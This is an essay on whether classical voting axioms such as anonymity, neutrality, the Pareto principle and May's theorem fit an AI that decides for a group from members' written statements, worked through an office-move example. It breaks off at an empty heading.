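# Whether classical voting axioms are the right standard when an AI decides for a group from written statements

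## What the voting axioms require and what written reasons add

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' votes, rankings or judgments into one decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began it in eighteenth-century France by examining particular voting methods. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead started with properties that one might want a method to have, and asked which methods have them.

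In voting theory, an axiom is a property that a rule for group decisions has to satisfy in every case. The word is a little misleading because it suggests the more or less indubitable truths that axioms express in geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and accepted that satisfying all of them is sometimes undesirable.

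Arrow and most of his successors had in mind ballots that record choices or rankings without reasons. A large language model can also take reasons into account. Each member of a group writes a statement of what they want and why, and the model, here called the decider, names one option for all of them. People already use models in roughly this way. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three models on recommending one option to several users. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a wider shift in group decisions from adding up preferences towards giving reasons, and *Social Choice with Text* (2026), a position paper, sets out a research agenda for building text processing into decision procedures.

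Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat the classical voting axioms as a natural standard for an AI that decides for a group. They model deployed AI systems as functions from people's preferences to outcomes, which lets them apply the axioms to the systems' behaviour. They also grant that some stakeholders' preferences may deserve more weight than others' at particular stages of an AI system's development, which is hard to reconcile with the first axiom below.

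### A rule and four conditions on it

Three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to move to one of two offices, North or South. A vote for North counts as 1, a vote for South as −1 and an abstention as 0. A profile is a list of everyone's votes, so (1, 1, −1) means that Ana and Ben vote North and Chloe votes South. A rule for group decisions is a function $f$ that assigns a result to every possible profile, with 1 for North, −1 for South and 0 for a tie.

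The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that this table of inputs and outputs is the whole rule, so two procedures that always give the same results count as one rule, even if their steps differ. This suits language models rather well, because anyone can give a model profiles and record its outputs, even though nobody can read a decision procedure off its weights.

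Even with just three people, all of whom must vote, there are eight profiles with three possible results each, so there are $3^8$ = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are silly, and axioms are a way to rule those out.

*Anonymity* means that the result does not depend on which member holds which position. In symbols, $f(v_1, \ldots, v_n) = f(v_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, v_{\pi(n)})$ for every reordering $\pi$ of the members. If North wins when Ana and Ben vote for it and Chloe does not, North must also win when Ben and Chloe vote for it and Ana does not. A rule that counts Ana's vote twice violates anonymity because it gives North in the first case and a tie in the second.

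*Neutrality* applies the same idea to the options, so the result does not depend on how they are labeled. With two options, this means $f(-v_1, \ldots, -v_n) = -f(v_1, \ldots, v_n)$. If North wins when it leads two votes to one, South must also win when it leads two votes to one. A rule that picks South unless everybody wants North violates neutrality.

Under the *Pareto principle*, the group must not choose an option $y$ if every member $i$ strictly prefers another option $x$ to it, written $x\,P_i\,y$. So if Ana, Ben and Chloe all vote North, the decider must choose North, even if South has lower rent. Arrow's version applies to a group ranking instead of a single choice, and requires $x$ to rank above $y$.

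*Non-dictatorship* rules out a member who always prevails. There must be no $d$ such that $f(v_1, \ldots, v_n) = v_d$ in every profile where $d$ has a preference. Chloe is a dictator if the group's decision always matches her vote, however Ana and Ben vote. Getting her way once against the other two does not make her a dictator, because the definition covers every possible profile and she might lose in others.

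Anonymity already rules out dictators in any group of two or more, because the result would change if a dictator swapped votes with an opponent. But a rule can violate anonymity without having a dictator. If Ana has two votes and Ben and Chloe have one each, the rule favors Ana, but Ben and Chloe can force a tie by voting together against her.

Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, reports that theorists broadly regard anonymity and neutrality as "minimal demands", but ordinary institutions violate both without controversy. Shareholders get one vote per share, which violates anonymity. A jury that needs a large majority to convict but not to acquit violates neutrality, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the presumption of innocence may justify this asymmetry.

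### May's theorem

One more condition, *positive responsiveness*, is needed. If the result is a tie or North, and one member then moves towards North while nobody else moves, the result must be North. In symbols, if $v'_i > v_i$ for one member $i$, all other votes stay the same, and $f(v)$ is 0 or 1, then $f(v') = 1$.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives exactly one result (North, South or a tie) for every profile and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive.

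When two options get equal numbers of votes, anonymity and neutrality require a tie. Anonymity means it doesn't matter who cast which vote, so the result depends only on how many votes each option gets. If every voter switches sides, the counts are still equal, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie is unchanged when reversed.

If North leads by one vote and one of its supporters abstains, the votes are level and the result is a tie. By positive responsiveness, North wins when that vote is restored. Repeating this step shows that North also wins with a lead of two, and so on for any lead. By neutrality, South likewise wins whenever it leads.

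None of the conditions is redundant. For each one, Hansen (2009) gives a rule that violates only that condition, in a commentary with the same title as May's paper, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*.

| Condition broken | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exactly one result for every profile | Majority rule, except that level votes adopt both options at once |
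| Anonymity | Majority rule with one member's vote counted twice |
| Neutrality | North wins only with more than twice as many votes as South |
| Positive responsiveness | Only a unanimous vote decides; everything else is a tie |

So anyone who wants to depart from the majority between two options has to say which condition they are giving up.

The argument for majority rule is weaker with three options. May thought that a group could choose among more than two options by combining pairwise choices. According to Hansen, Arrow objected that this works only if the group's pairwise preferences are transitive (if it prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it prefers $x$ to $z$). Group preferences are not always transitive. If three people rank the options $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$, majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Arrow also objected that with more options, several methods satisfy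 all of May's conditions, including plurality voting.

Arrow's theorem shows that, for three or more options, no method can produce a group ranking from every profile while satisfying the Pareto principle, non-dictatorship and the condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) recovers a nearly unique answer for three options, but only by adding conditions about spoiler candidates and new voters joining. The case for majority rule is clearest with two options, so a decider needs the strongest justification for departing from it there.

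### When the votes tie

May's theorem allows ties. A group that has to move offices by Monday cannot act on a tie, and neither can a decider that must name a single office.

Suppose Ben is away, Ana votes North and Chloe votes South. Xia proves that no rule that always names one winner can treat both voters and both options equally here. Suppose the rule names North. If we swap the names of the two offices, Ana's ballot reads South and Chloe's reads North, and neutrality requires the answer to change to South. But Ana and Chloe could have produced the same two ballots by trading votes, and anonymity requires the answer to stay the same after a trade, so it must still be North. The same contradiction follows if the rule names South.

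The same problem arises in many larger groups. Xia cites Hervé Moulin's result that anonymity, neutrality and a single guaranteed winner are incompatible exactly when the number of options is a sum of divisors of the group's size, each greater than one. With two options, this happens in every group with an even number of members, and with three options, in every group whose size is a multiple of three.

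Two people choosing among three options therefore seem to escape the impossibility. But if Ana ranks the options $x, y, z$ and Chloe ranks them $y, x, z$, the only choice that treats $x$ and $y$ alike is $z$, which both rank last. The Pareto principle rules out $z$ because both prefer $x$ to it, so no acceptable choice remains once that principle is added. The same is true for any group that splits evenly between $x$ and $y$ and ranks everything else below them.

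In practice people break the tie and give up one of the axioms. Choosing whichever tied option comes first in a fixed order violates neutrality, and giving a chair the casting vote violates anonymity. For this reason, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) works with rules that may return several winners. The paper uses the judgments of 1.3 million people to choose between outcomes in self-driving car dilemmas.

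Feys (2026) states the point more generally in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*. When the data do not distinguish two candidates, a procedure must either leave them tied or use something outside the data, such as a coin flip or alphabetical order. Any decider that has to name one office will therefore violate anonymity or neutrality on some tied profiles, and it would be odd to fault it for that.

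Feys's condition also allows written statements to break a tie, because his argument applies only where the candidates are interchangeable in all of the data, and the statements are part of the data. If Ana and Chloe each write that their preferred office is ten minutes nearer home, their statements mirror each other and the tie remains. If one of them writes something with no counterpart in the other's statement, the input is no longer symmetric and a decider could choose between the offices without tossing a coin, though this doesn't settle whether that difference should decide the matter.

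### The same votes with reasons attached

When Ben comes back, the votes are (1, 1, −1), and majority rule selects North. A tie is impossible with three voters and no abstentions.

Ana and Ben each write that they slightly prefer North because it saves them ten minutes on the way to work. Chloe writes that she prefers South because she uses a wheelchair and North has no lift. A model reads the three statements and picks South.

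Plenty of people would pick South too. Their grounds are nowhere on the ballots, which contain two votes for one office and one for the other. The statements add three things:

- Reasons: why a member prefers what she prefers. Ana's is the commute and Chloe's is the missing lift.
- Stakes: how much the decision affects a member's interests, whatever she feels about it. Ten minutes a day is at stake for Ana. For Chloe it is whether she can get to her desk.
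- Intensity: how strongly a member prefers one option to the other. Ana and Ben both wrote "slightly".

Stakes and intensity are easy to confuse. They agree in this case, but they don't have to. Chloe is used to bad buildings and might have mentioned the lift in one mild sentence, while Ana might have written a furious page about her ten minutes.

Arrow had a principled reason for designing axioms that ignore strength of preference. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so on his view nobody can say how much more strongly Chloe must want South to make up for Ana's wanting North. If he was right, a rule loses nothing by leaving out strength of preference, even when that information is available. Many economists and philosophers have since disagreed. Arrow also wanted a method that a group could adopt before anybody knew what its members would want, so his conditions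 cover every possible profile of preferences.

Until very recently, there was also a practical reason to use ballots instead of free text. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) wanted people's input on AI to be natural to give, informative, and usable by developers. They wrote that comments in an open text box met the first two requirements but not the third, at least with the methods of the time. They did foresee that a language model might translate free text into formal preference data, such as a partial ranking. The text then becomes a ballot before any rule is applied, and the classical axioms apply unchanged. A decider that chooses directly from the statements skips the translation and so loses the guarantee that only the ballots count.

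The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow illustrates the problem with leaving circumstances out. Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and the group must decide whether to take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is for the transfer and Peter is against it. If their fortunes were reversed, the same transfer would take from a poor man to enrich a rich one, but Paul would still be for it and Peter against. A rule that looks only at preferences, and that treats any two pairs of options alike when the pattern of preferences is alike, has to give the same answer both times. The economist Paul Samuelson, discussing a similar case, said that one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be "speechless at this requirement".

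Amartya Sen, another economist, concluded that some group decisions need more information than rankings contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using rankings alone is easier to justify if the rule is a way of voting than if it is a way of judging which outcome is better for everyone. An AI that reads about the lift and picks South seems much closer to judging outcomes than to counting votes. Ana and Ben may not have agreed to that, since they may have thought they were voting.

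### Which axiom did the model break?

The model returned −1 for the profile (1, 1, −1), where majority rule returns 1. By May's theorem, the model must therefore violate at least one of his conditions.

Choosing South does not violate the Pareto principle, because Chloe prefers South. Nor does it violate non-dictatorship, as far as one decision can show. But if the model is anonymous and neutral on the ballots, it must violate positive responsiveness. It chose South when the votes were two to one for North, so by neutrality it must choose North when they are two to one for South. If one of those South voters switches to North, North has two votes to one. By anonymity it does not matter whose votes they are, so the model chooses South, and North loses the decision because it gained a vote.

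This explanation is unlikely. The model more likely gave Chloe's vote extra weight, which breaks anonymity, or favoured the building with the lift, which breaks neutrality, and a single decision fits either explanation.

A third description is that the model violates a condition people tend to skip, that every profile has exactly one result. If Chloe had written that she likes the café near South, the three ballots would have been the same, but the model would probably have picked North. In that case, no function from ballots to results describes what the model does, and May's theorem, which is about such functions, does not apply to it.

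A defender of the model can argue that it may treat everybody alike when all its input is considered, since any member who used a wheelchair would have got the same answer, and so would the group if South had been the building without a lift. Ana and Ben can reply that majority rule was attractive because nobody had to trust anyone's reading of anyone else's needs, and that they lose this protection when a decider may return different answers to identical votes. May's theorem cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the input is, and so about what treating the members and the options equally would mean.

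## Restating anonymity and neutrality for written statements

Let $s_i$ be member $i$'s statement and $b(s_i)$ the ballot it contains. If we ignore for now that a real model may answer the same input differently each time, a decider is a function $g$ from lists of statements to results. It is a voting rule in May's sense only if there is a function $f$ of the ballots alone such that $g(s_1, \ldots, s_n) = f(b(s_1), \ldots, b(s_n))$ for every list of statements. So a decider is not a voting rule if it picks South because of the missing lift but would pick North if Chloe had mentioned only the café, with every ballot unchanged.

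It is hard to call different results from identical ballots a fault in themselves, because anyone who thinks that the lift should outweigh two short commutes, but that the café should not, has to accept them. But then it is unclear what anonymity means. It requires that the result not depend on which member holds which position, and a position could be a vote alone or a vote together with everything the member wrote about it.

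A symmetry axiom such as anonymity or neutrality is incomplete until someone lists the rearrangements of the input that it covers. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Symmetric majority rules*, make this list explicit. They call a rule $U$-symmetric if each rearrangement in a set $U$ changes the result only in the corresponding way. In symbols, $F(p^{(\varphi,\psi,\rho)}) = \psi F(p)\rho$, where $\varphi$ renames the members, $\psi$ renames the options, and $\rho$ either reverses every ranking or leaves them all unchanged. Anonymity is the case where $U$ consists of all renamings of members, and neutrality is the case where it consists of all renamings of options. The list can be longer than one expects. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026), which is about groups that sort objects into categories, has one neutrality axiom for the objects and another for the categories.

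### Four swaps

When members write statements, their ballots and circumstances can change separately, so each axiom has two versions. The *ballot-level* version applies to the ballots alone, and the *text-level* version applies to whole statements. Each of the four swaps in the office example starts from the original statements, for which the model chose South.

In the *statement swap*, Ana and Chloe exchange everything they wrote, so Ana's name is now on the text about the wheelchair and the missing lift, and Chloe's is on the one about ten minutes. Text-level anonymity, $g(s_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, s_{\pi(n)}) = g(s_1, \ldots, s_n)$, requires the decider to choose South again. A decider passes if it chose South because of the missing lift, since the group still includes someone who cannot get to her desk in North. It would fail if it had chosen South because of Chloe's name or because her statement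 came last.

In the *ballot swap*, Ana and Chloe exchange only their votes. Chloe still uses a wheelchair and North still has no lift, but she now votes for North, while Ana votes for South even though she would lose ten minutes. The votes are (−1, 1, 1), which is still two to one for North, so ballot-level anonymity requires the decider to choose South as it did before. But the decider chose South for Chloe's sake, and she now wants North, as does Ben. Many people would therefore choose North, which would violate the axiom.

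The *name swap* exchanges the words "North" and "South" in every statement and building description. Ana and Ben now want South, and Chloe wants North because South has no lift. Text-level neutrality requires the answer North, which is the new name of the building chosen before. A decider that chose the building because it has a lift passes. One that chose South only because it was listed first fails if South is still listed first after the swap, since it will answer South again. Such habits are common. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), all but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option on a menu to some degree.

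Finally, the *preference swap* reverses everybody's vote but doesn't change the facts about the buildings. Ana and Ben vote for South, Chloe votes for North, and North still has no lift. Ballot-level neutrality requires the result to reverse too, from South to North. A decider that still chooses South violates this requirement, even though South has a lift and two of the three people now want it.

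Unlike a single decision, the ballot swap and the preference swap can show whether the model gave Chloe's vote extra weight or favoured the building with the lift. The table also includes a third decider, which follows the majority unless a member objects to an office she cannot use.

| | Axiom requires | Wheelchair user's vote outweighs the others | Always the office with the lift | Majority, with a veto over unusable offices |
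|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original statements | | South | South | South |
| Statement swap | South | South | South | South |
| Ballot swap | South | North (fails) | South | North (fails) |
| Name swap | North | North | North | North |
| Preference swap | North | North | South (fails) | South (fails) |

The veto rule fails twice, even though its answers in those two rows match what the majority wants. I also think it is the most sensible of the three.

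Any decider that chooses South at the start and passes all four swaps must do something absurd. While the circumstances stay fixed, the result depends only on the ballots, so May's theorem applies. A decider that chose South and passed both the ballot swap and the preference swap would violate positive responsiveness, because gaining Ben's vote could make North lose. Anyone who thinks South was the right answer therefore has to give up ballot-level anonymity or ballot-level neutrality.

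### When a vote and its reason are one sentence

The ballot swap assumes that the vote in a statement can be replaced without changing the rest. Suppose Chloe wrote "I prefer South because North has no lift". Swapping the vote gives "I prefer North because North has no lift", which nobody would write, and if the decider responds strangely, the incoherence may be the cause. The tester has to split the sentence into separate claims: "Chloe uses a wheelchair", "North has no lift" and "Chloe prefers North". These are coherent together, but they omit Chloe's point that she wants South because North has no lift.

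Other statements contain no separate vote. If Chloe writes only "I couldn't get to my desk in North", her vote has to be inferred from her circumstances, so there is no way to change one and keep the other. It is also unclear whether a word like Ana's "slightly" is part of her vote and should move with it, or describes Ana and should stay with her.

A system can separate ballots from reasons by first turning each text into a ballot. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) describes such a system, in which a language model maps each review to an assessment under a fixed protocol, and a later step combines the assessments into a ranking. The assessments serve as ballots, which a tester can exchange at will. However, the members' reasons may still affect the result by influencing the assessments.

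Conitzer and colleagues sketch an interpretation model that explicitly uses a person's features, along with their verbal feedback, to produce a number. The same sentence can therefore produce different ratings for different people. This can be justified, since "not bad" is high praise from some people. But applying an anonymous voting rule to these ratings doesn't make the whole procedure anonymous, because the model may already have treated people unequally when it converted their words into numbers.

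### Do circumstances matter apart from well-being?

Economists have also had to choose between these swaps. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, consider rules that rank options using each person's utility, meaning how well off that person would be, and other information, such as whether somebody works hard. The usual anonymity axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when people's utilities are exchanged and everything else is left in place. They find this unattractive because some people think that hard work, for example, justifies special consideration. Their own axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when utilities and other characteristics are exchanged together, as in the statement swap, so it forbids only special treatment for being a particular person.

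They then prove that, under two further conditions, the weaker axiom implies the stronger result. *Pareto indifference* means that two options rank equally if everybody is equally well off in both. *Independence* means that the ranking of two options depends only on information about those two. A rule that satisfies both, and that covers every possible combination of information about at least three options, must rank options using only people's utilities. If the rule also satisfies the weaker anonymity axiom, swapping any two people's utilities doesn't change the ranking.

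The proof is easiest to follow with four options. Suppose Ana is hardworking in options $x$ and $y$ and lazy in options $z$ and $w$. Everyone is as well off in $z$ as in $x$, and as well off in $w$ as in $y$. By Pareto indifference, $x$ ties with $z$ and $y$ ties with $w$, so $x$ beats $y$ exactly when $z$ beats $w$. In a second case, the utilities are the same, but Ana is lazy in all four options. By independence, $z$ and $w$ are ranked as before, and by Pareto indifference, $x$ again ties with $z$ and $y$ with $w$. So $x$ beats $y$ in the second case exactly when it does in the first, which means Ana's work habits don't affect how $x$ and $y$ are ranked.

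This theorem does not justify ballot-level anonymity, because its utilities are levels of well-being, which ballots do not contain. Chloe would be much worse off if she could not reach her desk, so a decider that follows the theorem should consider the information about the lift as evidence of how she would fare. But it must not favour Ana for working hard.

Amartya Sen thinks that facts can matter even when they make no difference to anyone's well-being. Suppose a hungry man has a well-being of 40 and a rich man has 100. Giving some of the rich man's food to the hungry man changes these levels to 70 and 80. Letting the hungry man, a sadist, torture the rich man instead of giving him food produces the same levels. By Pareto indifference, if the gift of food is an improvement, then so is the torture. Sen would rather reject Pareto indifference than accept this. Blackorby and colleagues reply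 that torture is no substitute for nutrition, and that people condemn torture because of beliefs about what it does to its victims, which they would have to set aside in this example.

That seems a fair reply about torture, but smaller cases are harder to dismiss. If Ana and Ben promised Chloe last year that the next office would have a lift, many people would say the promise matters beyond its effect on anyone's welfare.

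### Anonymity in the literature on AI

Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is a meaningful requirement for AI systems. A system may affect some people far more than others, and those it affects less have a weaker claim to consideration. A system can also satisfy the axiom by ignoring everybody, since it then treats everyone equally.

When a decision affects members unequally, that is a good reason to reject ballot-level anonymity. It is a weaker reason to reject text-level anonymity if people's statements describe how the decision affects them, and the paper's model allows a stated preference to be a description in ordinary language. Text-level anonymity doesn't settle whether members with more at stake *should* count for more.

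The objection about ignoring everybody is more serious because it applies at both levels. In the table above, the decider that always names the office with the lift passes three of the four swaps without looking at any votes. Bachmann and colleagues therefore turn to the participation axiom, under which nobody may get a worse result by taking part, and call it a first step towards guaranteeing people some influence. The axiom does not guarantee influence by itself, because a system that ignores everybody also satisfies it.

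They also think it unreasonable to demand that a complex, partly random system always satisfy an axiom, and would instead measure how often it does. For participation, a tester collects many inputs and counts how many pairs of an input and a person meet the condition. The Pareto principle is harder to measure because it involves comparing pairs of outcomes, and a system that writes text has too many possible outputs to compare them all. One shortcut is to sample alternative outputs and count how often everybody would have preferred one of them. Another is to check whether people prefer what the system produces when it receives no preferences, which would mean that asking for their preferences made the output worse.

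The same idea works for the four swaps, where the failure rate is the share of answers that differ from what the axiom requires. Bachmann and colleagues warn that rates like these depend heavily on the dataset. For example, a decider that mishandles only the statements of wheelchair users would score very well on a test set of a thousand office moves in which nobody uses a wheelchair.

Conitzer and colleagues, who want social choice theory to guide AI alignment, leave open whether democratic norms such as anonymity carry over to AI development. Their reasons for departing from anonymity concern how informative each vote is, not who is affected. Some evaluators have more experience than others, and some have taken their opinions from other evaluators, so that two votes contain little more information than one. These reasons make sense when people are estimating the same thing, such as whether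 an answer is true. They make less sense when people are saying what they want for themselves, since Ben still has to travel to North every morning even if he got his opinion of it from Ana.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) examine whether several axioms apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer. They find no clear translation for the majority criterion, under which an option that most voters rank first must win, because the training produces scores for answers, including answers nobody has seen yet, rather than a winner. This is no reason to drop the criterion for a decider that names one of two offices, since that decider does pick a winner.

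Dai and Fleisig rewrite other axioms, including the one about Condorcet winners. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of its rivals. Their version replaces the majority with an average, and applies when an option's advantage over its rivals, averaged over the whole population, exceeds some margin. They describe this as capturing the idea of majority preference, but the average and the majority can favour different options. If Ana and Ben each prefer North by 1 point and Chloe prefers South by 8, the majority favours North, while the average favours South by 2 points. The rewritten axiom takes strength of feeling into account, which a reader could not tell from its name alone.

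### Should every option start out equal?

Few people would object to text-level neutrality, since a building's name is no reason to move there. Ballot-level neutrality excludes much more, because a rule that satisfies it has to ignore what the options are. Ignoring the options' content looks wrong in at least three kinds of case.

Some choices seem to belong to one person. If two options differ only in whether Ana goes to the cinema tonight, her preference should presumably decide between them. A rule that lets her decide treats this pair of options differently from a pair of offices. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no rule that works for all possible preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle and also let even two people each decide one pair of options alone.

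Blackorby and colleagues give a variant of one of his examples, retold here with Ana and Ben. A violent film is showing. In option $x$ only Ben sees it, in $y$ only Ana does, and in $z$ nobody does. Ben would prefer that nobody see it, but he would rather see it himself than have Ana see it, because he fears for her character. His ranking is $z, x, y$. Ana would most like Ben to see it, because she thinks it would help him face the realities of life. Otherwise she would like to see it herself, so her ranking is $x, y, z$.

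Whether Ben goes is his own business, so he decides between $x$ and $z$, and he chooses $z$. Ana decides between $y$ and $z$, and she chooses $y$. But both of them prefer $x$ to $y$. If the decider picks $x$, it overrides Ben's right; picking $z$ overrides Ana's, and picking $y$ violates the Pareto principle.

Blackorby and colleagues think that such rights exist because some choices affect the person who holds the right much more than anybody else. Here each friend cares a great deal about what the other does, so that justification doesn't apply, and the paradox disappears if the rights lapse in such cases. Written statements would help a decider apply this solution because they can explain why Ben minds about Ana's evening, while a ranking shows only that he does. I find the solution a little too convenient, though. People most need a right to their own evenings when others disapprove of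 how they spend them, and a right that lapses whenever others mind enough wouldn't protect them then. Excluding the awkward preferences in advance isn't an easy escape either, according to *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, which argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom runs into a version of the same paradox.

A group can still give Chloe a veto over North. If everybody prefers North, so does Chloe, and she has no reason to use her veto. The clash needs at least three options and two people with rights, so it becomes a concern when a group lets its decider settle several personal matters in one package.

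A group may also want to protect the status quo. Suppose the three colleagues already work in South and move only if everyone agrees. This rule violates ballot-level neutrality, because two of them can keep the group in South but can't move it elsewhere. The rule has a practical benefit, since moving costs money and takes effort, and a group that follows every bare majority might move often. A default also settles ties. According to a theorem by Bubboloni and Gori, no rule for producing a strict ranking of three options from three people's votes can treat all members alike and all options alike. Such a rule becomes possible if it still treats all members alike but may treat the status quo differently from the other two options.

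However, the rule protects whatever is already in place. If the colleagues worked in North, the same rule would keep Chloe in a building she cannot use for as long as one person wanted to stay. A decider that reads statements also risks counting the same drawback twice. Ana may already have written that the team would lose a week by moving. If the decider gives weight to that, and the rule then requires unanimity because moves are disruptive, the lost week counts twice against moving. I think a special majority is easier to defend as protection against a decider that misreads people than as a way to account for drawbacks that members can describe themselves.

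The name swap won't reveal this kind of favouritism. If the statements say that the group works in South, swapping the names everywhere also changes which office is the current one. To detect the favouritism, a tester has to change only the sentence that says where the group works now.

The remaining case is harm to outsiders. Suppose a food bank uses the ground floor of South and would have to close if the colleagues moved in. None of the three voters depends on it. Bachmann et al. would count everyone affected as a stakeholder, with advocacy groups or public bodies speaking for those who cannot take part directly, and Conitzer et al. suggest representatives for small children and animals. Including these outsiders still treats the options equally, since South then loses because of people's objections rather than a penalty built into the rule. But if two hundred people use the food bank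 and each gets a vote, the three colleagues would have little say over their own office.

The alternative is a constraint, such as a rule that the group will not choose an office if that means evicting somebody. This breaks ballot-level neutrality, but it seems to me the better choice when the harm is serious and the outsiders are numerous or hard to consult. We should still be able to say who would be worse off without it. Blackorby and colleagues hold that one option can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. They call changes that fail this test empty gestures, and a handicap for South that protects nobody would be one.

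### If no two statements are alike

A sceptic can object that text-level anonymity forbids almost nothing, because it applies to members who exchange whole statements, and no two people write the same statement. A decider could favour Ana by giving extra weight to whoever cycles in from Mill Lane, or to whoever uses semicolons. It would still pass the statement swap, because Chloe would have got the extra weight if she had written Ana's statement. Likewise, a decider that always prefers the brick building passes the name swap.

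I think the objection is right about text-level anonymity on its own. Blackorby and colleagues say much the same of their weaker axiom, which rules out only special treatment based on identity alone. Their framework relies on other conditions for further restrictions, but those conditions need utilities, and a decider has only text.

The usual fix is to agree in advance on *admissible grounds*, the differences between members or options that may affect the result. Let $a(s_i)$ be the ballot and the admissible grounds in statement $s_i$, with everything else deleted. Anonymity then means that two lists of statements must get the same result if they contain the same entries $a(s_i)$, in any order. If $a$ keeps only the ballot, this is the ballot-level axiom, and if it keeps the whole statement, it is the text-level one. Most groups will want an axiom between these two.

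Suppose the colleagues agree that the only ground that counts is whether a member is able to use a building. Ana's and Ben's statements then each reduce to "North, can use both", and Chloe's reduces to "South, can use only South". The decider may treat the lift case differently from the café case, because in the café case Chloe's statement would reduce to "South, can use both". It may not take account of Mill Lane or semicolons, and if Ana replaces her one mild sentence with a furious page about her ten minutes, the answer must stay the same.

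Under this condition, whenever everyone can use both buildings, the decision can depend only on the ballots, so a decider that is also neutral and positively responsive has to follow the majority. The group gets majority rule by default, with exceptions only where an agreed ground applies. This restores much of the protection that Ana and Ben, who may have thought they were voting, had lost.

How much the restated axioms rule out depends on how coarse the permitted distinctions are. Bubboloni and Gori study rules that divide the members into subcommittees beforehand and treat people alike within each one. If every member forms a subcommittee of one, every possible rule qualifies and the sceptic's objection holds again. The formal condition also doesn't show whether a division is fair. The paper gives two examples of unequal treatment, a president who breaks ties and a committee that discriminates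 between job candidates by gender, and the mathematics is the same for both.

A list of grounds can also be too short. Suppose Ben has a restraining order against someone who works next door to South. Nobody thought of that when the group agreed that only physical access would count, so a decider that keeps to the agreement has to ignore it. A broader ground, such as whether a member can safely use the building, would cover his case, but then somebody has to judge what "safely" includes and whether what Ben wrote is true. If the decider makes that judgment, Ana is again relying on its reading of Ben's needs. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off. A group can choose how broad to make its grounds, and it can ask the decider to name the ground it relied on, so that the others can at least dispute it.

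Finally, the group has to decide on the grounds. Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide democratically how much weight different stakeholders get, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. Since there are no agreed grounds yet, the natural procedure is an ordinary vote in which every ballot counts the same. It helps to hold the vote early and to make the grounds apply to all future decisions, because Ana might break her leg next winter and need access herself. In a group of three, though, everybody already knows who uses a wheelchair. Ana and Ben could vote, two to one, that access does not count, and Chloe would then have to look for protection outside the group, for example in disability law.

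## Deciding whether members with more at stake should count for more

If Ana and Ben vote down access as a ground, each of the three colleagues has had one vote, although only Chloe stood to lose the use of her desk. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) think equal votes are the wrong procedure in such cases, and that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stakes in it. Her stakes depend on her interests, meaning how well her life goes under each option, so Ana gets no extra votes for writing a furious page about ten minutes. Equal votes are right when everybody has about the same amount at stake, which they find a reasonable assumption for national elections.

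Their principle builds on an older one, which Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* traces to Roman private law and the maxim "what touches all must be approved by all". *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) discusses a modern version, in which a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. This version determines who should be included, but not how much each vote should weigh. Proportionality determines both, because it weights votes by stakes and so gives anyone with nothing at stake a weight of zero.

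Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that most institutions already give people say roughly in proportion to their stakes. A town's residents vote on its affairs, and outsiders get a weight of zero. If democracy meant equal power for everybody, the whole world would have to vote on every town's affairs.

Under this principle, the users of the food bank in South would get votes, and their votes would probably count for more than Ana's or Ben's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would presumably accept that, so a group that wants to keep the decision to itself needs some other reason to do so.

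### Three arguments for proportional power

The usual defense of "one person, one vote" is that it shows equal respect. According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, this argument depends on equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes put those with a lot to lose under the control of people whom the decision hardly affects, which is hard to describe as respect. They don't extend the argument to competence. They call John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes unacceptable, since knowing more about an issue gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Experts should gain influence by persuading voters. By the same reasoning, a decider may learn from a well-informed statement, but it shouldn't give the writer's own preference extra weight for that knowledge.

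The second argument appeals to autonomy. If everyone has an equal vote on every decision, people are equally autonomous, but none of them has much autonomy, because the group controls each person's life. Everyone has more control over their own life if each person has more power over the decisions that affect them most.

An example from Angell and Huseby, adapted here to the office, has three people and three proposals. Ana wants a bike rack, Ben wants a quiet room and Chloe wants an adjustable desk. Each item is worth 5 points to the person who wants it and minus 1 point to each of the others. With equal votes, every proposal fails two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, every proposal passes five to two, and everyone ends up 3 points better off. Majority voting on each issue separately therefore rejects all three items, even though every member would rather have all three than none.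 The Pareto principle, applied to whole packages, rules out that result, so a group that insists on equal votes for every separate issue can violate it.

The third argument is about results, and it rests on a theorem.

### The theorem

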